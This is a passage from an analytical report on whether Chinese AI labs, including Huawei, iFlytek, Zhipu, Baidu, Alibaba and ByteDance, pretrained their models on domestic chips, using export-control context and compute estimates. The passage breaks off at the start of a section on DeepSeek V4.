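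If Huawei started Pangu Pro MoE from Qwen's parameters instead of training it from scratch, part of the model's ability would come from Alibaba's pretraining, probably on Nvidia chips, which would make it a mixed-hardware model. Huawei would also have skipped the early part of training, when a model with random parameters is most likely to become unstable. Training on the 13 trillion tokens that Huawei claims would still take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a substantial run on Ascend from either starting point. Yoon and colleagues tested only Pangu Pro MoE, so their result isn't direct evidence about the two Ultra models, though it does make Huawei's claims less credible.

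### Later Pangu releases

Huawei has since published more code and weights, but not always more detail about its clusters. The model card for *openPangu-R-72B-2512* gives 74 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and 24 trillion training tokens. It identifies the training hardware only as Ascend and doesn't include the chip generation or the number of chips. The model's width is 4,608, against 5,120 for Qwen-2.5 14B, so Huawei couldn't have copied Qwen's matrices into it unchanged.

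The openPangu-2.0 family followed in the summer of 2026. Its larger model, Pro, has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Huawei pretrained it on about 34 trillion tokens, according to 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). That is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than for V3 but only a third as many as for Pangu Ultra. In its technical report, Huawei makes no comparison with other companies' models but acknowledges that it is clearly behind the best ones in complex software engineering.

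Sources conflict on which chips Huawei used to train its 505B openPangu model. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) says Huawei did all the pretraining on 910Bs. But 智东西's summary of the technical report describes work on scheduling for clusters of CloudMatrix 384 supernodes. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) confirms that these supernodes contain 910Cs. The 910C is more likely because the summary is closer to the source, though Huawei could have used both.

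Richard Yu, the Huawei executive who presented the family, said Pro's size was modest because most of Huawei's computing power went to other Chinese companies and it kept only a limited amount, according to 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026). Huawei has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells chips, but the explanation is consistent with the shortage that other Chinese labs describe.

In September 2026 Huawei released the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning code for openPangu-2.0 (TechNode, *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code*, 2026). The framework can train a model from scratch or continue from a checkpoint (李, *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, 2026). Other labs can now try Huawei's methods on their own Ascend clusters, which would test those methods better than another Pangu model would. Huawei claims a 30% gain in training efficiency for the family, but the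 figure means little without a baseline. By mid-November Huawei was offering a successor, openPangu-2.1-Pro, on its cloud service (EconoTimes, *Huawei Cloud Adds openPangu-2.1-Pro to Its MaaS Platform*, 2026).

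## iFlytek and Zhipu, two labs barred from buying American chips

Huawei trained Pangu on its own accelerators. iFlytek and Zhipu don't make accelerators, so their experience is a better guide for other Chinese labs. iFlytek, based in Hefei, built its business on speech recognition and sells to schools, hospitals, courts and state companies. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and calls itself Z.ai abroad. American sanctions gave both a reason to try domestic chips. The US Commerce Department has put them on the Entity List, its list of organizations that need a license to receive controlled American technology.

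### What the listing stops

iFlytek joined the list in October 2019, one of 28 Chinese organizations named in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The reason had nothing to do with language models. According to Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Government Adds Chinese Governmental and Commercial Organizations to the Entity List* (2019), a law firm's summary, the department linked all 28 to mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Sellers can still apply for a license, but officials presume they will refuse it, as EY's *US Bureau of Industry and Security adds 28 Chinese entities* (2019) explains.

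Zhipu followed iFlytek onto the Entity List on 16 January 2025, along with several subsidiaries named in the Federal Register (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2025) gives Zhipu's contribution to China's military modernization as the reason and sets a presumption that export license applications will be refused.

A listing covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country (Federal Register, 2019), so a Chinese distributor with Nvidia servers already in a Shenzhen warehouse can't legally sell them to iFlytek without a license. But the wording is about moving hardware, so it doesn't take away chips a listed company already has, and it doesn't obviously stop the company from renting time on another Chinese company's servers.

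The listing hurt iFlytek much more than Zhipu because it came earlier. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and iFlytek could never legally buy one without a license, while Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu could buy A100s until October 2022 and H800s for a year after that. iFlytek therefore needed an alternative about three years before its competitors did. Zhipu trained its 130-billion-parameter GLM-130B on 768 A100s in 2022, and its engineers had worked with Nvidia's software for years before it was listed. When that happened in January 2025, export rules had already stopped ordinary sales of the H800 to everyone in China, so Zhipu mainly lost access to the H20 and, later, the chance to apply for H200s.

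### iFlytek's Spark models

In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei announced Feixing-1, which they described as a 10,000-card domestic cluster for training large models. Three months later iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly trained entirely on domestic hardware. It has made similar claims about its reasoning models ever since.

| Model | Released | Parameters (active) | Hardware claim |
|---|---|---|---|
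| Spark X1 | January 2025 | – | "Fully trained" on Huawei chips |
| Spark X1.5 | November 2025 | 293 billion (30 billion) | Whole system runs on domestic computing, with no Nvidia content |
| Spark X2 | February 2026 | – | Trained on fully domestic computing |
| Spark X2.5 | September 2026 | 293 billion (30 billion) | Trained and served on domestic computing |
| Spark-X2.6 | October 2026 | 293 billion (30 billion) | Built on fully domestic computing; runs on a 10,000-card inference cluster |

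The claim about X1 is the most specific, because it names the chip maker. *China releases Spark X1 deep reasoning model* (Liu, 2025) reported at the launch that iFlytek and Huawei had developed the model jointly. In April 2025 iFlytek told China Daily that it had trained X1 fully on Huawei's chips and that a joint research team was working on better domestic hardware for training. So iFlytek got unusually close support from Huawei for a customer. Huawei also had engineers in DeepSeek's office, but iFlytek had been working with Huawei on training for more than a year by the time DeepSeek reportedly turned to Huawei's Ascend chips.

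Descriptions of later versions are less specific. TMTPost's *iChina's Flytek Launches Spark X2 Large Model* mentions only "domestic computing power", which could mean Ascend, another Chinese chip or a combination.

A rough calculation shows that the claims are at least feasible. Suppose iFlytek pretrained its 293-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3 (iFlytek's launch announcements give no number):

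*6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations*

*10,000 chips × 57 TFLOPS ≈ 5.7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second*

*2.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 5.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 4.7 million seconds, or about 55 days*

The 57 TFLOPS is the speed per chip implied by Huawei's own figures for Pangu Ultra MoE. If iFlytek's engineers got about the same speed from each chip, a cluster of the size announced in 2023 could have finished the training run in two months. That makes the claim believable, but it isn't evidence that the run happened.

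The one efficiency figure published with X1.5 is hard to use. Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* reports that "reasoning efficiency" rose from 25% to 84%, with no baseline. It can't be MFU, because 84% is far above what any real training run reaches. It may be a percentage of an Nvidia chip's speed, but then its meaning depends on which chips are being compared. DeepSeek got about 343 TFLOPS from each H800 when training V3, and 84% of that is 288 TFLOPS. That would be 77% of a 910B's peak, which isn't credible, or 38% of a 910C card's, which is possible. The figure may also describe how fast the finished model runs rather than how fast iFlytek trained it, because Chinese uses the same word, *tuili*, for "reasoning" and "inference".

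### What iFlytek claims for Spark-X2.6

iFlytek released Spark-X2.6 on 22 October 2026 and published the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*, reports that the model can handle a million tokens of text at once and that iFlytek has deployed it on a domestic 10,000-card cluster. This is an inference cluster. It is easy to misread the number as the size of the training cluster, particularly since Feixing-1 was also a 10,000-card system, but the announcement gives no number of training chips.

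iFlytek's chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said Spark-X2.6 had broken through "the efficiency bottleneck of long-horizon task training on domestic chips". Long-horizon tasks are jobs that take an AI agent many steps, such as fixing a fault in a large program. Labs normally teach them through reinforcement learning, so the remark, taken literally, is about post-training.

X1.5, X2.5 and X2.6 are also the same size, with 293 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active, and X2.6 came out only 45 days after X2.5. iFlytek probably pretrained one model and has been improving it since, rather than starting from random parameters each time. If so, the later releases add little evidence about pretraining on domestic chips, and the claim rests on a single run, which iFlytek must have completed by November 2025.

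Outsiders have had little to test. The catalog entry *Spark X2.5 293B*, from LLM Reference, lists that model's weights as unreleased. Anyone with a computer that has enough memory can now run X2.6 and check iFlytek's benchmark scores. Liu Qingfeng played down those scores at the launch, saying the model does better in schools, hospitals and courts than on public tests. Outsiders would find that much harder to verify. No one can confirm the hardware claim from the weights, and iFlytek did not announce a token count, chip count or running time when it launched the model.

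### GLM-Image

Zhipu's clearest claim about domestic training concerns GLM-Image, a much smaller model that generates pictures. Zhipu released it in January 2026 and described it as the first open-source multimodal model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*. (A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, here text and images.) eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* wrongly calls it China's first fully domestically trained AI model. iFlytek had made that claim for Spark 3.5 two years earlier, and Huawei had published its Pangu papers in 2025.

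*How GLM-Image Generates High‑Quality Text‑to‑Image on Huawei Ascend Chips*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the stages that ran on Ascend as data preprocessing, large-scale pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhipu used Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers, which contain 910B chips, and Huawei's MindSpore framework. This description is much more specific than "domestic computing power".

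GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter part lays out the picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes a sentence, and a 7-billion-parameter part turns the tokens into pixels. Zhipu adapted the larger part from GLM-4-9B, a language model it had released earlier, so "trained entirely on Ascend" applies to the work of turning that model into an image generator. It doesn't cover the original training of GLM-4-9B, whatever chips Zhipu used for that.

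Training GLM-Image is a much smaller task than training a flagship language model. By a common rule of thumb, training needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's running averages. GLM-Image would need about 256 GB, or four 910Bs. GLM-5, the flagship that Zhipu released a month later, has 744 billion parameters and would need nearly 12,000 GB, or about 186 chips, before counting any intermediate results. GLM-5 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so training it on Ascend would involve the communication problems that took up so much of Huawei's work on Pangu Ultra MoE. Zhipu didn't have to solve those problems to train GLM-Image.

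The finished model was respectable but not the best. *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that it scored 95.24% on the English part of a test of text in images, compared with 95.61% for a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Image and 98.9% for Seedream 4.5. It scored 84.78% on following complicated prompts, compared with 88.32% for Qwen-Image.

### How GLM-5 came to be called Ascend-trained

GLM-5 came out on 11 February 2026, and many accounts soon described it as trained on Huawei chips. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, evidently updated since) reports that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend 910Bs and calls this the model's most strategically significant aspect. *GLM-5*, an article on Hugging Face, attributes the claim to Reuters and adds that Zhipu used MindSpore, but notes that Zhipu hadn't confirmed any of this.

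Reuters reported something different on the day of release. Citing Zhipu's statement, it wrote that the company had developed GLM-5 "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", including chips from Huawei, Moore Threads, Cambricon and Kunlunxin. The wording is awkward, and a reader who misses "for inference" will conclude that Zhipu trained the model on those chips. The 910B and MindSpore details match GLM-Image, which Zhipu had released only weeks earlier. Somebody probably merged the two stories, and later writers copied the mistake.

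The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), does not support the merged version. Zhipu trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens with 40 billion active parameters, which takes about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice as many as V3. The pretraining sections describe in detail how the team saved memory and kept chips busy, but not which chips it used. They mention Nvidia's H800 only in a remark about how DeepSeek designed V3. At the speed Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE, the run would have taken about 139 days on 10,000 910Bs. That would have been slow but possible, so arithmetic alone doesn't rule out Ascend.

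Domestic chips appear in a separate section on deployment. Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese makers' platforms and uses Ascend as its example. With 16-bit numbers, the model's parameters take up about 1,490 GB, too much for an Atlas 800T A3 server, whose eight 910C cards hold 1,024 GB. Zhipu therefore compressed the experts, which make up most of the model, to 4 bits and most of the rest to 8 bits. It also merged 13 small operations that prepare data for attention into one, so that the chip's cube and vector units could work in parallel. These changes make a finished model run faster or fit in less memory. Zhipu claims that a single Chinese server then performs about as well as "dual-GPU international clusters", but doesn't name the GPU.

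Zhipu's use of FP8 in reinforcement learning suggests that at least this stage ran on something other than Ascend. It generated the model's practice answers in FP8 to save time, but the Ascend 910 generation has no native FP8 support, and the first 950s were due in the same quarter as GLM-5, too late to be useful.

The other detail concerns a routine that picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for the model's attention. Zhipu tried a version written in Nvidia's CUDA and found that it didn't always pick the same tokens from the same input. The model got drastically worse within a few training steps, so the team switched to a slower routine that gives consistent results. Engineers who test CUDA routines during training are most likely using Nvidia chips, but some Chinese chips can run translated CUDA code, and neither detail is evidence of which chips Zhipu used for pretraining.

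Zhipu's stock-exchange filing is consistent with this. The company is listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* stresses "the importance of computing power autonomy" in a section on core technologies. The filing describes the GLM-5 work with domestic chips as joint design of software and hardware, and reports inference efficiency comparable to that of leading foreign chips. It makes no claim about training. Such an omission is usually weak evidence, but Zhipu had just publicized training a 16-billion-parameter image model on Ascend chips. If it had done the same with GLM-5, which is 46 times as large, it had no obvious reason to leave that out of a report to investors.

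The filing also shows that Zhipu's capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025. At $30,000 a chip, the 2025 figure would buy only about 350 H100s, so Zhipu evidently didn't buy a new cluster for GLM-5. It relies heavily on outside computing providers, and one in China could have offered it Nvidia chips, Ascends or both. Nvidia chips are the most likely hardware for most of GLM-5's training, given the clues from reinforcement learning and Zhipu's long experience with Nvidia's software, but nobody has documented this. Four months after the release, Shen still knew of no top Chinese model pretrained on domestic chips.

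### Zhipu's domestic clusters in 2026

Zhipu has since acquired far more domestic hardware. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, cites unnamed people who said in July that the company had built a one-gigawatt computing center that uses only Chinese chips to train and deploy GLM models. They also said Zhipu had bought XCore Sigma, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences whose software helps different makers' chips run the same models. Zhipu didn't immediately comment. Its shares rose 37% that day after falling more than 40% in a week.

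The center can't have trained GLM-5, which was already five months old. It is also unlikely to have pretrained GLM-5.2, Zhipu's flagship at the time, unless parts of the site were running well before it was finished. The "1GW-class" figure in TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) may describe the planned power supply rather than the chips installed. A full gigawatt would power 500,000 to 670,000 accelerators at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each. Three weeks later, TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that Zhipu was adding just over 50,000 Chinese chips.

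Even 50,000 chips would be plenty for pretraining. If they were 910Bs running at 57 TFLOPS each, they could repeat GLM-5's entire training in about four weeks. But Zhipu's filing describes a shortage of computing power since February 2026 as demand for its models exceeded supply, so serving customers was an obvious use for the new chips. The plan to train on them concerns future models and comes from anonymous sources.

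### A broad claim and a narrow one

If iFlytek's account is accurate, Spark is the more important case. It would mean that a company other than Huawei pretrained a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 300 billion parameters on Chinese chips by late 2025, soon after DeepSeek reportedly failed with R2. GLM-Image shows much less, even if Zhipu's account is true, because the model is small and was built from an existing one. But Zhipu's claim is easier to assess because it specifies the servers, framework and training stages, while iFlytek offers little evidence beyond its own word for a whole series of models.

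There is some reason to take that word seriously. Since 2019, iFlytek has needed a license to buy modern Nvidia chips legally, and it has worked with Huawei on training since at least 2023. If it had rented Nvidia servers, it would have been lying repeatedly to shareholders and to the state customers who care most about domestic hardware. But those customers also give it a strong motive to make the claim as broad as possible, and a phrase like "fully domestic computing power" doesn't rule out early experiments on other hardware or data borrowed from models trained elsewhere.

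Zhipu sells to developers in many countries, most of whom care more about how well GLM writes code than about which chips trained it, so it has little need to disclose what hardware it trains its flagship models on. The law also gives it little incentive to advertise Nvidia chips. Neither lab has published anything like the chip counts and live cluster data China Telecom released in late 2026 for its own Ascend-trained model.

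## Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance move some training to domestic chips

iFlytek had to start looking for an alternative to Nvidia in 2019, but Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance could keep buying for years. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that these three and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Baidu also designs accelerators through its chip unit, Kunlunxin, and Alibaba through T-Head, while ByteDance mostly buys domestic chips from other companies. With both kinds of hardware available, they can move one model at a time to domestic chips and keep Nvidia for the models they can least afford to delay.

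### Baidu's Kunlun cluster and Qianfan-VL

In April 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, announced that the company had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800s. He said it could train several models the size of DeepSeek's at once, each with hundreds of billions of parameters, or let 1,000 customers fine-tune models with billions of parameters. He didn't say that Baidu had trained a model of DeepSeek's size on the cluster.

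Five months later, Baidu published *Qianfan-VL* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes three vision-language models trained entirely on P800s. The models take images and text as input and answer in text. They have about 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Baidu designed them mainly for business documents, such as contracts and invoices. A single training job used more than 5,000 P800s, about a sixth of the number in Li's cluster.

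Baidu didn't start from random parameters, though. The two larger models began as Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, and all three used an existing image encoder called InternViT. The only new part was a small adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Training then had four stages:

| Stage | Tokens | What Baidu trained |
|---|---|---|
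| Connecting images to text | 100 billion | the adapter only |
| General knowledge | 2.66 trillion | all parameters |
| Documents, charts and mathematics | 0.32 trillion | all parameters |
| Following instructions | 1 billion | all parameters |

When the engineers skipped the first stage, the loss became unstable early in the second. They also used answers from DeepSeek-R1 as examples of step-by-step reasoning, so Nvidia hardware contributed to the finished models at both the start and the end of the process.

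It was still a large amount of training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the usual formula gives:

*6 × 70 billion × 3 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

That is about 40% of what DeepSeek V3 needed. Meta had used Nvidia H100s to train the underlying Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, so Baidu's part of the work was roughly a fifth of Meta's. Dong and colleagues don't report how long the training took. 5,000 P800s would have needed about 51 days if each did 57 TFLOPS of useful work, the speed implied by Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra MoE.

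Baidu reports a "scaling efficiency" of over 90%, which is easy to confuse with MFU:

*scaling efficiency = speed per chip in a large cluster ÷ speed per chip in a small one*

The scaling efficiency figure is good evidence that Baidu's links and software could keep thousands of P800s working together, but it doesn't show how fast each chip was. A chip that runs at 100 TFLOPS in a small cluster and 90 in a large one has a scaling efficiency of 90%, and so does a chip that drops from 20 to 18.

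Dong and colleagues credit part of the result to the P800's design, which has separate circuits for communication and matrix multiplication. On Nvidia's chips, the two can compete for the same processing units. When DeepSeek trained V3, for example, it set aside 20 of each H800's 132 units for communication. Baidu's software sends a large matrix in pieces and multiplies each piece as it arrives, which cut the time for large operations by 40%. Qianfan-VL also avoided the communication between experts that mixture-of-experts models require, because it is built on Llama and Qwen2.5-3B, which are dense models.

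The 70-billion-parameter model was competitive in its specialty. It scored 94.75% on DocVQA, a test of questions about documents, against 95.75% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 78.6% against 73.9% on MathVista, which tests mathematics with pictures. It did worse on MMMU, a broad test of college-level knowledge, scoring 58.3% against 65.8%. Baidu attributes the lower MMMU score to gaps in its training data, and there is no evidence in the results that the chips were responsible.

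### ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5

Baidu trained its 2025 flagship, ERNIE 4.5, on Nvidia chips. The ten models in the family, released that summer, have up to 424 billion parameters, of which 47 billion are active, and Baidu's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) was up to 47%, according to TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025). Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training*, a guide published with its code, lists 96 Nvidia H800s as the minimum for pretraining the largest text model. It also includes a setup for 2,016 chips, the same number of H800s that Baidu's technical report gives for the run with 47% MFU.

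If Baidu divided by the H800's 16-bit peak, its 47% utilization works out to about 465 TFLOPS per chip, compared with the 385 that DeepSeek measured for V3. Both companies did much of the arithmetic in FP8. Baidu hasn't published a comparable speed for the P800. The Qianfan-VL paper doesn't include one, which is a little suspicious because Baidu had just shown with ERNIE 4.5 that it knew how to measure training speed.

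ERNIE 5.0 came next. Baidu announced it in November 2025 with 2.4 trillion parameters, and the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) adds that fewer than 3% are active for each token. Baidu trained it from scratch on text, images, audio and video together. The infrastructure section doesn't name a chip maker, but it contains several clues:

- Baidu built on the training system it had used for ERNIE 4.5, including FP8 arithmetic.
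- The engineers used CUDA's memory management to stop chips from running out of usable memory.
- Experts on different servers exchanged tokens through DeepEP, a communication library that DeepSeek wrote for Nvidia chips.

Together, these details make Nvidia by far the most likely hardware for ERNIE 5.0. The phrase "Heterogeneous Resource Optimization" in the same section refers to using the servers' idle CPUs to run practice tasks during reinforcement learning, not to mixing Nvidia and Kunlun chips.

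In September 2025 The Information, citing four people, reported that Baidu was experimenting with its Kunlun P800 chip to train new versions of its flagship model, ERNIE. This was the first report of the flagship moving to Kunlun. The same people said that Alibaba was using its own chips for smaller models. Both companies still relied on Nvidia for their most advanced work.

A stronger claim appeared in June 2026, when Eastmoney reported in *百度昆仑芯拟赴港IPO 估值瞄准500亿美元* (2026), an article on Kunlunxin's planned Hong Kong stock-market listing, that the chip unit had finished training an "important version" of ERNIE 5.1 on an all-domestic cluster. Eastmoney also reported that Kunlunxin had delivered several clusters of 10,000 P800s since 2025.

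"Important version" could mean the main ERNIE 5.1 model, a smaller sibling or an update. Baidu designed ERNIE 5.0 so that one pretraining run produced both the full model and smaller ones, and a version with 36% of the total parameters performed nearly as well as the full model. If Baidu made ERNIE 5.1 by continuing to train one of these models, the training done on domestic chips could be much less than a full pretraining run. Kunlunxin was also seeking a valuation of about $50 billion, which gave it a strong incentive to present the work favorably. Qianfan-VL makes the claim plausible, but without a token count or a stage of training, the claim doesn't establish that Baidu pretrained a flagship model on P800s.

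Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), published on 5 November, introduces a model with 280 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, pretrained from scratch on 33.5 trillion tokens. In the introduction, Baidu mentions designing the model and the training system together but doesn't name the system's chips. Pretraining on that many tokens takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than V3 required. One of the 10,000-card P800 clusters could have done it in about eight weeks at 57 TFLOPS per chip, and a modest number of H800s could have done it in the same time.

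### Alibaba's next Qwen

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on the company's earnings call of 19 November 2026 that "Qwen is already training its next-generation model on T-Head's domestic chips", as translated from the Chinese transcript in CFi.CN's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型，AI产品年化收入已超过100亿美元* (2026). The transcript misspells "Zhenwu", so its wording may not be exact, but TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) gives the same meaning. Wu's statement is better evidence than the anonymous accounts of 2025 because he heads a listed company and was telling investors about work in progress.

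Wu said "train" (*xunlian*), which covers every stage, rather than "pretrain" (*yuxunlian*), and he described the training as under way. The Global Times headline, "next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips", can easily be read to mean that training is finished, although the article itself correctly reports it as ongoing.

On the same call, Wu also said that T-Head's chips should "fully support ultra-large-scale model training" by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). This suggests that the chips couldn't yet do everything a flagship model needed and that Alibaba hadn't yet moved its largest pretraining runs to them. Alibaba may therefore be using them to train smaller members of its next model family, to post-train a larger one, or to run part of the pretraining, with the rest on Nvidia chips.

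Wu's "next-generation" most likely refers to a successor to Qwen4 Max, the 2.4-trillion-parameter model he had just presented as newly released. IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026) reports that Alibaba said in September that Qwen4 was in training and that later versions, such as Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, would grow to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters. Wu made no claim about the chips that trained Qwen4 Max.

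A rough calculation shows why models of that size might have to wait. T-Head's current chip, the Zhenwu M890, has a peak of about 600 TFLOPS, if the single trade-press figure is right. Suppose the next Qwen has 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, and Alibaba trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

*6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations*

*10,000 chips × 600 TFLOPS × 30% MFU = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second*

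*1.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.8 × 10¹⁸ = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days*

Wu said T-Head's next chip, the V900, would have three times the M890's computing performance, which would cut this to 39 days. T-Head plans to start mass production in the first quarter of 2027, but Wu didn't expect large V900 clusters to be in commercial use until the second quarter. If Alibaba meets his first-quarter target for ultra-large training, it will probably do so mostly with M890s, and will need a lot of them.

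T-Head's chips had already been used for some smaller jobs. Ant Group reportedly used Alibaba chips for its early Ling models, and The Information's sources said Alibaba was training smaller models of its own on them in early 2025. These accounts don't identify Alibaba's models, so nobody outside the company can check how small they were. There is better evidence that Alibaba uses domestic chips for inference. Wu said Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's service for selling access to models, already ran on them. Alibaba also said in September that Qwen3.8 had, by itself, adapted a related model's serving software to a new T-Head chip, raising throughput by 96%.

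### ByteDance's Seed-OSS

Chi and Xu reported in the state-owned Global Times on 6 December 2026 that ByteDance's research division, Seed, had confirmed pretraining its Seed-OSS models on domestic chips. Unlike Wu's remark, this was explicitly about pretraining. The source was a talk at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony by Zhu Wenjia, who leads post-training for the company's large models. *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026), Eastmoney's reprint of a Shanghai Securities News article, quotes him giving Seed-OSS as an example of early work on domestic hardware and saying that its pretraining "was completed on domestic cards". Global Times reported his statement accurately, but all the coverage is based on this one talk.

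Seed-OSS is a family of open models that ByteDance released in August 2025. All have 36 billion parameters. There are two pretrained versions, one with artificially generated instruction data in its training mix and one without, and a third that ByteDance post-trained to follow instructions. They are dense models, and ByteDance gave the amount of training text as 12 trillion tokens:

*6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations*

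This is nearly 80% of the arithmetic that V3 took, but Seed-OSS was much easier to train. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state for its 36 billion parameters would fit on nine 910Bs, and a dense model again avoids the traffic between experts. On 10,000 910Bs, the run would have taken between two and eight weeks. The two-week estimate assumes the speed per chip that Huawei claims for its dense Pangu Ultra, and the eight-week estimate assumes the speed implied by Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra MoE.

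Zhu didn't name the chips, but Huawei's are the obvious candidate. In September 2024 Reuters cited unnamed people who said that ByteDance planned to train a new model mainly on Huawei's 910Bs, and that it had ordered more than 100,000 that year but received fewer than 30,000 by July. ByteDance told Reuters that the premise was wrong and that it wasn't developing such a model. Seed-OSS came out 11 months later and might be that model under another name, but no published evidence connects the two. ByteDance also has other suppliers to choose from. Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*, reported that analysts saw the start-up Iluvatar CoreX as best placed to gain from ByteDance's spending and that Kunlunxin was also hoping for orders, but this was long after the Seed-OSS run.

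If Zhu is right, ByteDance had finished a respectable pretraining run on domestic chips by August 2025, the month the Financial Times reported DeepSeek's failure with R2. Both accounts can be true, because ByteDance was training a dense model of moderate size that it didn't depend on commercially, while DeepSeek was reportedly trying to build a successor to its best-known product in a few months. ByteDance took more than 15 months to mention the hardware, and outsiders who assumed in the meantime that Seed-OSS was trained on Nvidia chips would have been wrong.

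Zhu didn't say which chips ByteDance uses to train its flagship Seed models, which power its Doubao chatbot. The company's published work suggests it uses Nvidia's. Its 2024 paper on MegaScale, a system for large training runs, describes clusters of more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and a 2025 follow-up reports tests on 1,440 Nvidia Hopper chips. ByteDance also reportedly rents Nvidia chips abroad. Zhu described large-scale training on domestic hardware as a future step, saying the experience from Seed-OSS would help with bigger runs on the next generation of domestic cards.

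According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026), Zhu estimated that the leading American labs pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them artificially generated. He said Seed also wanted a much larger base model. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on that many tokens would take about 46 times as many operations as training Seed-OSS did.

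### From inference to flagships

The three companies have moved in roughly the same order, though the evidence gets thinner toward the end of it.

| | Baidu | Alibaba | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Sells the Kunlun M100, a chip made for inference | Model Studio runs on domestic chips | Reportedly used 910Bs mainly for inference in 2024 |
| Smaller or specialized models | Qianfan-VL, built on existing models | Unnamed smaller models, according to anonymous sources | Seed-OSS, pretrained from scratch |
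| Flagship training | An "important version" of ERNIE 5.1, stage unclear | Next-generation Qwen, under way, stage unclear | Larger runs planned on next-generation chips |

The order makes sense for a company that owns both kinds of chip. It can train a document reader or an open model on the new hardware and find the bugs while its flagship stays on schedule. If the run fails, it loses only that project. Shen said in June 2026 that Chinese labs were also experimenting with moving earlier and earlier phases of training onto domestic chips, working back toward pretraining.

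Companies tend to follow this sequence, but some have gone backward. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), which predates the export controls, describes a flagship model of up to 260 billion parameters that Baidu trained partly on its own GPUs and partly on thousands of Ascend cards at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen. The engineers found the Ascends fast at 16-bit arithmetic but poor at small operations and at inputs of varying size, so they had to divide the model's layers differently on the two systems. Adding 22% more cards and rebalancing the work raised throughput to as much as 2.1 times the earlier level, so most of the gain came from the rebalancing. Four years later, Baidu pretrained ERNIE 4.5 on Nvidia H800s.

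Chip makers are releasing products in a similar order. Baidu put the M100 on sale in 2026 and plans to release the M300, for both training and inference, in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026). Baidu also plans a 1,024-card supernode that it says will support training models with 5 trillion parameters. Alibaba's priorities have already begun to change. Wu told investors that T-Head's best chips would go first to developing models, at Alibaba and a few close partners, and that Alibaba would buy more chips from other makers, including Chinese ones, for inference.

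## What DeepSeek V4 was trained on

DeepSeek named the chips it used to train V3 and R1, but not those it used for V4, which it released in preview on 24 April 2026. Two months earlier, an unnamed American official had said DeepSeek trained its new model on Nvidia's most advanced chips. On release day, Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of V4's two versions. Both accounts could be true, because a developer can use different chips for different versions and stages of training.

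| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
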